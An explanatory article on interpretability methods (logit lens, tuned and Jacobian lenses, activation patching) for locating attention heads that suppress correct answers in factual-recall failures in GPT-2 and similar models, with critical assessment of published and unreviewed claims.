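# Logit lens and causal tracing of suppressor attention heads in factual recall failures

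## How a transformer recalls a fact, and how it can lose one

A language model recalls a fact when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model has to draw it from its trained weights. Models often fail at this. Sometimes the model does not know the fact, and nothing inside the network favours the right answer at any stage. In other cases, support for the right answer rises in the middle or late layers and falls again before the output. Researchers use several tools to find which part of the network caused the fall. The logit lens shows which tokens an intermediate layer favours. Activation patching, of which causal tracing is one form, swaps internal states between runs and measures the change in output, while ablation removes a part's contribution. The suspected part is often an attention head, a small unit that copies information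 from one token to another. A head counts as a suppressor head if ablating it raises the correct answer relative to a named rival on a stated set of prompts.

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, and from open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. These are small by present standards, but the methods need full access to a model's internal states, which these models allow.

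### From the prompt to a probability

All these models are decoder-only transformers: networks that process a text from left to right and predict the next piece of it. The text first becomes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). "The capital of France is" makes five tokens. For each one the model looks up a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token position, and every later part of the network adds something to it. GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each holds twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP layer, which works on each position separately. For a single position the update is

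$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the residual stream vector after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP layer. Ordinary code does not treat the heads as separate terms. It joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result, so each head really does make its own addition.

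The prediction for the next word comes from the last position, here the one that holds "is". A final normalisation rescales the vector there, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into one raw score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r_L), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}}$$

Each token has one row in $W_U$, and the logit of "Paris" is the dot product of its row with the normalised final residual stream vector. Before normalisation, that vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products. If we hold the final normalisation's rescaling factor at its value from that run, the logit therefore splits into one number per part, apart from constant terms, and we can ask which parts raised or lowered it.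 For example, one head might have added 1.3 and a late MLP layer might have subtracted 0.8.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, accepts that the residual stream is a sum but argues that this fact is of limited use. If a vector is added to the stream at a middle layer, the stream further on does not simply equal its old value plus that vector, because every later head and MLP layer recomputes its output from the altered input through non-linear steps. The note adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same trivial sense, with a weight of one on its most recent layer and zero on the rest. The contributions within a single run still add up, but a head's contribution does not predict what the model would output without that head, which only an experiment can show.

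### What a head reads and what it writes

At each position a head first decides how much to attend to the current position and each earlier one, and then copies something from there. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, leaving out scaling and normalisation,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends. It uses the matrix $W_{QK}$ to compare the vector at the current position $i$ with the vector at each available position $j$, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to one. The OV circuit applies the matrix $W_{OV}$ to the vector at the attended position to produce what the head writes, or adds to the stream, at position $i$. For our prompt, a useful head would attend from "is" to "France" (QK) and write a vector that points toward "France"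 or "Paris" (OV).

The two circuits work separately, which can cause errors. Once a head attends to "France" with a given weight, what it writes depends only on the vector at "France", not on anything at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely by attending back to "keep". The same head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. A head can therefore promote a wrong token even when no part of the network suppresses the right one.

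An OV circuit can also lower the logits of the tokens its head attends to. Elhage and colleagues examined the signs of the OV circuit's eigenvalues, traced from input token to output logit. A positive eigenvalue means that a set of tokens raises its own logits, and a negative one means that the set lowers them. By this measure, they judged ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model without MLP layers to be copying heads, meaning that attention to a token raises that token's own logit. They also noticed heads in which $W_{OV}$ had large negative eigenvalues, and tentatively suggested that these might clear old information out of the residual stream by writing its negative, perhaps only under certain conditions. A suppressor head would need the same basic design, because it has to attend to something and write against it.

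### The route to "Paris"

At the start, the stream at "is" holds nothing about France. Only heads move information between positions, so at some layer a head has to bring it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked for that layer in the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28. For each model, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that it answered correctly and stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions across a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which carry the relation ("the capital of"), cut it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last position before the subject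 does.

By then the subject's own vector has changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and counted how many of its top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of such tokens approached 50% in the upper layers, against 4.1% for the averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2. When they zeroed ten consecutive MLP layers at the subject's last token, starting early in the network, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore add most of the related information to the subject's vector, and the upper attention layers pick out the piece needed to complete the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top token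 was the final answer. MLP layers did so in 31.3%. Where attention extracted the answer in this way, the answer had ranked around 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads were doing more than carrying over a finished answer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, describe a different last stage. They gave GPT-2 medium one solved example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At the last position, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They compare this to a function call, in which the model sets up the argument (the country), applies a function (get the capital), and leaves the result in place. The switch came from the output of a single MLP layer. When they inserted that output vector into a run on the nonsense sequence "table mug free China", it promoted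 "Beijing".

That demonstration is striking, but the results were less clean over the full set of countries. The intervention worked well only when the vector replaced six MLP layers at once. Even then, the right capital became the top token in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the intervention had little effect. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital, and they say they do not know how it fits with the one Geva and colleagues describe.

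In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 225 prompts without solved examples, using fifteen phrasings for each of fifteen countries. They replaced each head's output in turn with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about the specific country, and measured the direct effect on the capital's logit. L9H8 (head 8 of layer 9, counting both from zero) and L10H0 stood out as helpful. Both attend mainly to the country name and move it, for example "France", to the position of "is". The more they attend to the name, the further their output points toward its row in the unembedding matrix, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0.

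At layer 9 the country name is clearly present at the last position, where its probability can reach about 50%. At layer 10 the capital overtakes it. Lv and colleagues found that within this layer the country still led after the attention heads added their outputs, and the capital led after the MLP added its own. MLP10 therefore makes the switch, although its output is nearly perpendicular to the unembedding rows for both words. They propose that the output contains a component pointing away from the country and toward the capital. They used a regression to estimate this component as the part of the MLP output that a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming stream cannot explain. Within the plane defined by the two words' rows, the component has a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, compared with 0.361 for the whole MLP output. Cosine similarity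 ignores length, so the change in ranking across the MLP is firmer evidence than these figures.

L9H8 also does some of the conversion itself. Given a country's vector, its OV circuit often produces the capital among its top five tokens, even when the input is only the country's embedding. This is close to the extraction by heads that Geva and colleagues report. The two accounts probably describe a division of labour that varies with the relation and the model. For example, L9H8 plays no part when the prompt asks which company developed a product, but L10H0 still does.

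The scheme is less certain to hold outside the GPT family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but found that in models built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, factual associations sit more in the attention layers. Geva and colleagues also studied only correct answers, so their account identifies the steps that must succeed but not which one fails when a model is wrong.

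### Three things that pass for suppression

A fact can go missing at any of these steps. If the early MLP layers never load "France" with anything about Paris, or no head carries the information across, the answer may never appear at the last position at all. If it appears there and then declines, a later part has intervened. The word "suppression" gets used loosely for several of these situations, and it helps to separate them with some invented logits. Suppose "Paris" would have beaten "Lyon" if one head had stayed out of it:

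| What happens | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Paris minus Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 10 | 9 | 5 | +1 |
| A head writes against "Paris" | 7 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| A head raises "Lyon" | 10 | 12 | 5 | −2 |
| A head disrupts the delivery of "Paris" | 7 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

A head writes against the answer when its output has a negative projection onto the unembedding row for "Paris". The best-known case is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already occurs in the prompt.

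When a head raises a rival token's logit, the logit of "Paris" stays the same, but its probability falls because softmax probabilities must sum to one. Lv and colleagues describe something like this in the last layer of GPT-2 small, where heads promote common words such as "and" and dilute the answer. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so lowering "Paris" has the same effect as raising every other token by the same amount, and distinguishing the two requires a baseline. Lv and colleagues use the average logit over the vocabulary. The table uses the logit of "Rome", so the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks when a head lowers "Paris" but not when it raises "Lyon".

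When the model fails to pass the answer on, nothing has to push against "Paris". Geva and colleagues produced this failure artificially by blocking attention, which cut the answer's probability by more than half in the layers where blocking had the largest effect. In an unmodified model, it could happen when an early head alters the stream so that a later head attends to "The" instead of "France". Natural cases are hard to classify. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 fell from around 50% to 5%, and "located" became the most probable token. The cause could be weak delivery, a strong rival or both.

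Only a head that writes against the answer is a "suppressor head" in the plain sense, but ablation does not distinguish it from the heads in the other two cases. Removing the responsible head in any of the three cases returns the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" from −2 to +1, so all three heads pass the test for a suppressor head. Telling them apart requires checking what the head writes and whether later heads attend differently once it is removed. This problem occurs in GPT-2 small. Using patching, Lv and colleagues flagged L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that hurt the prediction of the correct capital. When they blocked the country information in those heads' outputs, the capital's probability rose only slightly, and they concluded that both heads mainly suppress the country's name.

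A null result from removing one head is also hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. They also note that later components can compensate for a missing head. A head could therefore be strongly suppressing "Paris" and still look harmless when an experimenter removes only that head.

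## Reading the answer at each layer with the logit lens

Before looking for a head that suppresses the correct answer, researchers need to show that the answer was present at an earlier layer and find the layer where it was lost. The usual tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. The lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

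### The procedure

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens by writing the model's output as a function of any earlier layer. Let $u_k$ stand for everything layer $k$ adds to the stream, heads and MLP together. The real output is then

$$p_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(r_l + \sum_{k>l} u_k\Big)\right)$$

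and the logit lens simply drops the sum:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r_l)\right)$$

So $p_l$ is what the model would output if every layer after $l$ added nothing. The method requires no training and uses a single forward pass.

For the prompt "The capital of Finland is", the experimenter runs GPT-2 small once and saves the residual stream vector at "is" after the embedding and after each of the twelve layers, which gives thirteen vectors. The experimenter applies the final normalisation with its learned parameters to each vector, then $W_U$ and softmax, and looks up the probability of "Helsinki" and of any rival. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a leading space, so it is easy to look up the wrong one. After "is", the right token begins with a space. If the answer spans several tokens, the lens can show only the first, which other words may share.

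The logit lens also works halfway through a layer, after the heads and before the MLP. Lv and colleagues used it this way to identify MLP10 as the source of the switch from country to capital. Applying the same matrices to the output of a single head or MLP is a different operation with its own pitfalls, and is part of the question of how to divide a fall among components.

Belrose and colleagues summarise the original post as showing that GPT-2's readings approach the final distribution fairly steadily from layer to layer. That final distribution may favour a wrong answer, so a correct answer can still rise and then fall across the layers.

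### "Helsinki" after layer 11

In the podcast episode *When Knowledge Battles Noise in GPT Models*, Arshavir Blackwell reports that GPT-2 completes "The capital of Finland is" with "the". After layer 11 of 12, the logit lens gives "Helsinki" a probability of 46%, more than any other token. After the final layer, that probability drops sharply and "the" ranks first. Blackwell reports the same pattern for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and for "blue" after "The color of the sky is".

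Blackwell numbers layers from one, but head names such as L10H7 use numbering from zero. In that numbering, his layer 11 is layer 10, and the fall happens in layer 11, the last in the model. Lv and colleagues, who also number from zero, found the same pattern in their GPT-2 small prompts, where the capital loses probability in layer 11, right after becoming the top prediction. In their experiments too, the model often ended up predicting a bland word, in this case "not".

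Blackwell repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. "Helsinki" reaches nearly 100% at layer 41, but "the" is still slightly more probable at the output. He adds that the high probability lasts for about ten layers. That cannot be right if it begins at layer 41, because only seven layers follow, so perhaps it begins earlier.

The larger model gives the more striking result, even though "Helsinki" loses by a narrower margin at its output. If "nearly 100%" means 99%, all other tokens together have 1%, so "Helsinki" leads each of them by at least 4.6 logits (the natural logarithm of 99), and the remaining layers have to remove that lead. A probability of 46% implies no such minimum. In GPT-2 small, "the" may already have been close behind "Helsinki", so a small change in the logits could have been enough to put it ahead.

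All this is an unreviewed demonstration by a practitioner. Blackwell made the show with Jellypod, an AI podcast studio, and his evidence is a few prompts he chose himself. He doesn't report the final probability of "Helsinki" or how often the pattern fails to appear. The larger sample from Lv and colleagues makes the late decline credible for capitals in GPT-2 small. "The" may not be an error, since the sentence could go on to "the city of Helsinki".

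### Probability, logit, logit difference and rank

Blackwell's 46% is a probability, which can fall when only a rival gains. To see by how much, take an invented vocabulary of two. The answer has a logit of 12.0 and its rival 11.5, so the answer's probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(12.0-11.5)}} \approx 62\%$$

The next layer raises the rival's logit to 14.0 and leaves the answer's at 12.0. On a plot of probability by layer, the answer falls sharply to 12%, even though its logit hasn't changed. The plot would look the same if the layer had instead cut the answer's logit to 9.5 and left the rival's at 11.5.

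The answer's own logit tells these two cases apart, but it can move for a reason that has nothing to do with either token. The final normalisation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift for each coordinate. Suppose a layer adds a large vector in a direction that affects neither token's score before the division by $\sigma$. It changes nothing about the answer or the rival, but it makes $\sigma$ larger. If $\sigma$ grows from 5 to 6 and the shift $\beta$ is zero, an answer at 12.0 falls to 10.0 and a rival at 11.5 falls to 9.6. GPT-2 does contain neurons that work in roughly this way, so a falling logit on its own is not proof that some component wrote against the answer.

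The logit difference is more reliable. In the last example it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 but keeps its sign. It equals $\ln(p_{\text{answer}}/p_{\text{rival}})$, so it doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens. It also remains informative near certainty, where probabilities are hard to tell apart. With two tokens, leads of 5 and 10 logits both give the answer a probability of about 100%. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the rival, and different rivals test different things. "Helsinki" minus "the" shows whether the model is about to name the city at once, while "Helsinki" minus "Stockholm" shows whether it prefers the right city. If the first difference turns negative in the last layer while the second stays large, the model has not confused Finland with Sweden. A logit difference also doesn't show which of its two tokens moved, so the answer's own logit is still worth plotting beside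 it, preferably relative to the vocabulary average.

Rank is the easiest measure to read, but it can stay the same when the answer's probability falls sharply. If the answer has a logit of 12 and a thousand other tokens each have a logit of 3, the answer has 89% of the probability. If the other logits all rise to 7, the answer's probability drops to 13%, but it still ranks first because every other token has a lower logit.

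Tracking the answer's rank instead of its probability seems to have hidden a late decline in earlier work. Merullo and colleagues described a last stage, which they called saturation, in which the capital has become the top token and stays there until the output. Lv and colleagues did not see this in GPT-2 small, where the probabilities of both the country and the capital dropped sharply towards the end. Merullo and colleagues had put a solved example before each question, which might have explained the difference, so Lv and colleagues repeated their own experiment with zero, one and two solved examples. The late decline appeared each time, though it was milder with examples. Lv and colleagues concluded that the solved example had not created the saturation stage and that Merullo and colleagues had overlooked the decline because they tracked rank. The two observations are compatible, since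 a capital can lose much of its probability and remain the top token, but a plot of ranks would not show that loss to someone looking for suppression.

### Why an early reading can be wrong

The logit lens works only if a direction that represents "Helsinki" at the output also represents it in the middle of the network. The architecture does not guarantee this. A network could give exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors between layers and undo the rotation at the end. The lens would then return nonsense until the last layer, even if the answer were already present in earlier layers. Trained models tend to keep roughly the same coordinates because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but how closely varies from model to model.

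Belrose and colleagues consider the plain lens reasonably good for GPT-2 but unreliable for several other model families. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, the lens shows no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers. For such a model, the layer where "Helsinki" first appears may only be where the hidden state's coordinates start to match the output's.

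Belrose and colleagues name several causes. A few coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than the rest, and they are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Even with these removed, the covariance of the coordinates drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer. The lens also replaces all later updates with zero, which is arbitrary if their average is non-zero and the model relies on it.

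The lens can also be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each vocabulary token's probability over a large amount of text, once at an intermediate layer and once at the output. If the lens is unbiased, the two averages should agree. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers (in KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

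This bias matters when interpreting a rise-and-fall pattern. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 on all kinds of text, then "the" will gain probability in layer 11 on all of it, and specific answers will lose probability. Part of the drop for "Helsinki" would then be a correction that the last layer always makes, unrelated to factual recall. An experimenter can check this by comparing the average probability of "the" after layer 10 with its average at the output, using ordinary prose. The bias figures come from GPT-Neo, so they do not show how large the effect is in GPT-2.

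### Two corrected lenses

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which passes the vector through a learned translation before the usual steps:

$$p_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l r_l + b_l)\right)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. Training starts from a translation that changes nothing and adjusts it over 250 steps to minimize the difference between the reading and the model's final distribution, while the model stays fixed. Training the translations for all layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Directions that strongly affected the lens's output also tended to strongly affect the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 of Pythia 410M.

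The training target makes the tuned lens less useful for finding suppression, because the translation learns to approximate what the remaining layers usually do. If the last layer regularly moves probability from names to common words, a good tuned lens will make the same move at layer 10, and the drop will shrink or vanish from the plot. The logit lens and the tuned lens therefore work best together. A drop that appears only in the logit lens is probably a general adjustment. If the drop also appears in the tuned lens, the average behaviour of the later layers does not predict it.

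The tuned lens does not always smooth away a rise and fall. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks, not factual prompts, and put wrong labels on the solved examples. With the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the output.

An older variant, which nostalgebraist devised for GPT-Neo, keeps the model's last layer as part of the lens. It is a poor choice for the Finland example because every reading would already include the effect of the suspected layer.

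Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct the coordinates in a different way. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $l$ alters the final residual stream, at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. They average these effects over positions and over a thousand prompts:

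$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial r_{l,t}}\right], \qquad p_l^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l r_l)\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The average covers later positions, so a high-ranking token is one that the current vector makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, by looking for intermediate concepts that the model needs to reach an answer but that do not appear in its output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six kinds of prompt tested. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and substantial on multilingual prompts and prompts with typos. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed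 the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and even the plain logit lens did better at most layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider this intended because they built the J-lens to expose intermediate content. By default, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last sometimes made the readings noisier. They suspect that the last layer mostly calibrates predictions. Omitting it is useful for studying late suppression because this version of the J-lens, unlike the tuned lens, does not build the last layer's adjustments into its readings of earlier layers.

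An independent, unreviewed test on GPT-2, by a self-described beginner who wrote the code with AI help, did not reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. It used 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model finally preferred. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and was negligibly better at the remaining one. Fitting it to 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference. These results count less against the J-lens because Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that it predicts the next token badly. The J-lens also did worse at anticipating the tokens one to five places further on, which counts more against it because that task is closer to its purpose. The test did not examine hidden intermediate concepts, so it does not bear on the main claim about Sonnet 4.5.

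In the same test, deleting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ made the J-lens beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But its top guesses were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different tokens across the 60 prompts. Common tokens are right often enough that a lens can get a good average rank by guessing them without using any information about the prompt. Anyone who reports a good average rank should therefore also check the top tokens.

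The plain logit lens is a sensible place to start looking for where GPT-2 loses "Helsinki", with the tuned lens as a check. The choice of lens may matter even for a late drop, because GPT-2 small has only twelve layers and its last one is a large share of the network, so some of the computation is still to come after layer 10. In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, all three lenses give nearly the same reading.

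### Normalising the last layer twice

A coding error can create a false drop in the last layer, where Blackwell and Lv and colleagues report a real one. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, can return the residual stream after every layer. For GPT-2 small it returns thirteen vectors per position, and only the last has already passed through the final normalisation. A loop that normalises every vector before multiplying by $W_U$ will therefore normalise that one twice.

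If the learned scale $\gamma$ were the same for every coordinate, the second pass would do no harm. In trained models it differs between coordinates, so multiplying by $\gamma$ again gives the coordinates with a large scale too much weight. As an invented example, take a vector with four coordinates, which after centring and division by $\sigma$ are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The scale is $\gamma = (1, 3, 1, 3)$ and the shift is zero. The unembedding row for "Helsinki" is $(4, 1, 0, 0)$ and the row for "the" is $(0, 2, 0, 0)$.

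| | Vector before unembedding | "Helsinki" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised once (correct) | (1, 3, −1, −3) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Normalised twice (error) | (0.45, 4.02, −0.45, −4.02) | 5.8 | 8.0 |

The model outputs "Helsinki", but the faulty plot shows "the" overtaking "Helsinki" at the last layer. The earlier layers look right because the code handles them correctly.

The experimenter can catch the mistake by comparing the lens reading for the last layer with the model's actual output probabilities. The two must match, apart from rounding, because the calculations are the same. If they differ, the experimenter should multiply the last vector by $W_U$ directly, or take the final point of the plot from the model's own logits.

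In the Finland example, the model outputs "the", so "Helsinki" does lose first place, regardless of what code produced the plot. The size of the drop in its probability is less certain without a final probability to compare against the model's output.

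## Deciding whether a wrong answer hides a known fact

A rise-and-fall pattern points to a hidden fact only if the model's eventual answer is false and the true answer is stored in the model. When GPT-2 follows "The capital of Finland is" with "the", for example, it has not yet given a false answer. A logit lens plot doesn't show whether either condition holds, so experimenters have to check both when they choose their prompts.

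### False answers and postponed answers

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "The city of Paris" has answered correctly, although the name comes after three other words, whereas completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris" is false. Someone who looks only at the first output token will count both as failures, because neither answer begins with the right name.

Counting non-answers such as "the" together with false answers can greatly inflate the apparent rate of suppression. Suppose a model completes 100 prompts about capitals and gives the right city 30 times, a false city 10 times and "the" 60 times. The right city rises and falls in all 60 of the "the" cases but in only 2 of the 10 false ones. Counting every output other than the right city as a failure gives 62 suppressed facts in 70 failures, or 89%, while the rate among false answers is 20%. The same mistake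 affects the search for suppressor heads, since a head that suppresses "Paris" relative to "the" may only influence whether the model puts a name or an article after "is".

The simplest remedy is to let the model keep writing. If it continues with "the city of", the experimenter can add those words to the prompt and apply the lens again at "of", where the name should come next. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, count an output as correct if the answer appears within the first ten tokens. An automatic search would count "not Paris" as correct, so they removed outputs with negations from the correct set.

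Solved examples in the prompt can also make a model begin with the answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that models without instruction training often began with a filler word when given a bare question, so they put three solved questions before each prompt. In every model, at least 94.7% of the fully correct outputs then began with the answer itself. Failures could still begin with filler more often, since this check covered only correct outputs. A first-token test can also mislead when an answer has several names. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 358 cases they counted as first-token failures began with the first token of another accepted name.

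Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, compare only capitalised tokens, which excludes "the" by design. This comparison shows which name the model favours at that position, but the model might have written something else there, followed by a different name.

The answer key needs checking too. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) illustrates late suppression with a question about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The supposedly truthful answer, "yes", leads through most of the network, and the last layers switch to "not both drinks". But a gin and tonic is made with gin, not tequila, so on this description the last layers corrected the answer.

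### HallScan's 20,000 prompts

The postponed-answer problem is directly relevant to a claim about GPT-2 small. Upadhyay, an independent researcher who released the HallScan error-detection software, ran 20,000 factual prompts in seven categories through the model. A forum post, *Found consistent internal activation patterns preceding hallucinations in GPT-2*, reports peaks of 18% for "Paris", 35% for "Berlin" and 46% for "Tokyo" in blocks 10 and 11. According to the post, block 12 then removed the answer every time, and the average suppression layer was exactly 12.0. The work is unreviewed, and the post includes a request for help submitting it to a preprint server.

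A late decline is credible, since Lv and colleagues found one for capitals in the same layer. It is much harder to believe that the decline happened every time, because a model with 124 million parameters would then have retrieved the right answer to all 20,000 questions and lost it each time. An average of exactly 12.0 in a model with twelve blocks also means that every prompt scored the highest possible value, which suggests a problem with the measure. The measure might count any fall in probability, however small, or the code might normalise the last layer twice.

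GPT-2 small also tends to output "the" or "not" on capital prompts, so many of the 20,000 cases may be postponed answers. The labelled prompts are public, so anyone could check this by having GPT-2 generate ten more tokens on each and counting the false answers. Until someone does, HallScan's figure is not evidence of how often GPT-2 fails to output a fact it has stored.

Upadhyay describes a second pattern, in which attention to the relation word ("capital") collapses in the last block before an error. It appeared in four of six errors by a custom model with 806,000 parameters, but six errors are too few to conclude much.

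### Checking that the model has the fact

Once an answer is clearly false, the experimenter needs separate evidence that the model could have given the true one. The most natural test is to ask the same question in other words. Jiang and colleagues wrote up to four phrasings for each type of fact and called a fact known if the model answered some phrasings correctly and others incorrectly. Comparing those phrasings is also useful because the subject and the correct answer stay the same while the model's response changes.

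A lucky guess can pass this test, however. If a question has ten equally likely answers, such as which sport an athlete plays, a model that guesses at random each time will be right on at least one of four phrasings 34% of the time ($1-0.9^4$). The problem is worse with repeated sampling, because twenty random guesses would include the right sport 88% of the time. A single correct sample is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact. The experimenter should check whether the right answer appears more often than comparable wrong ones.

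Sampling can also miss a fact that the model knows, so a long run of wrong samples doesn't prove that the fact is missing. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly, by an internal measure, but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated samples.

Adding solved examples to a prompt can elicit a fact that the bare question does not, because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give. They also change the computation being studied and can reduce the late-layer drop in the correct answer's score, so a logit lens plot from the bare prompt and a knowledge test with examples describe two different runs.

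Multiple choice is easier still, since the model only has to recognise the answer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) asked four models open questions about countries, cities, languages and sports, then repeated them with four options in four different orders. An error counted as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the four orders. Near misses made up 60% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B, 52% for Gemma-2-9B and 6% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Random guessing in each order would produce about 5%, so the test gives almost no sign of hidden knowledge in the smallest model. In the larger models, some near misses may come from ruling out implausible options rather than recalling a fact.

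### Missing knowledge and failed selection

Yu and colleagues tried to sort errors by cause. They ran about 80,000 queries with a single right answer, such as the capital of a country, through three models. They applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP layer at the subject's last token and checked where the true answer ranked. If it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they classed the error as failed selection, meaning that the model had retrieved the answer when processing the subject but did not select it. Otherwise they classed it as missing knowledge.

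| | Llama-2 (7B) | Pythia (6.9B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from missing knowledge | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

They supported this with patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens, kept the noise samples that shifted the model towards the true answer, and then copied single states between the runs with and without noise. The states that mattered most came from lower MLP layers at the subject for errors caused by missing knowledge, and from upper attention layers at the last position for errors caused by failed selection.

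The subject's embedding was more strongly associated with the true answer in failed selection than in missing knowledge (1.17 against 0.47 on Yu and colleagues' scale), but in both groups its association with the false answer was stronger still (1.69 and 0.81). Noise was also more likely to repair a failed selection. Their table shows slightly lower output entropy when knowledge is missing (4.54 against 4.76), which means the models are more certain in those cases, although Yu and colleagues write that they are less certain.

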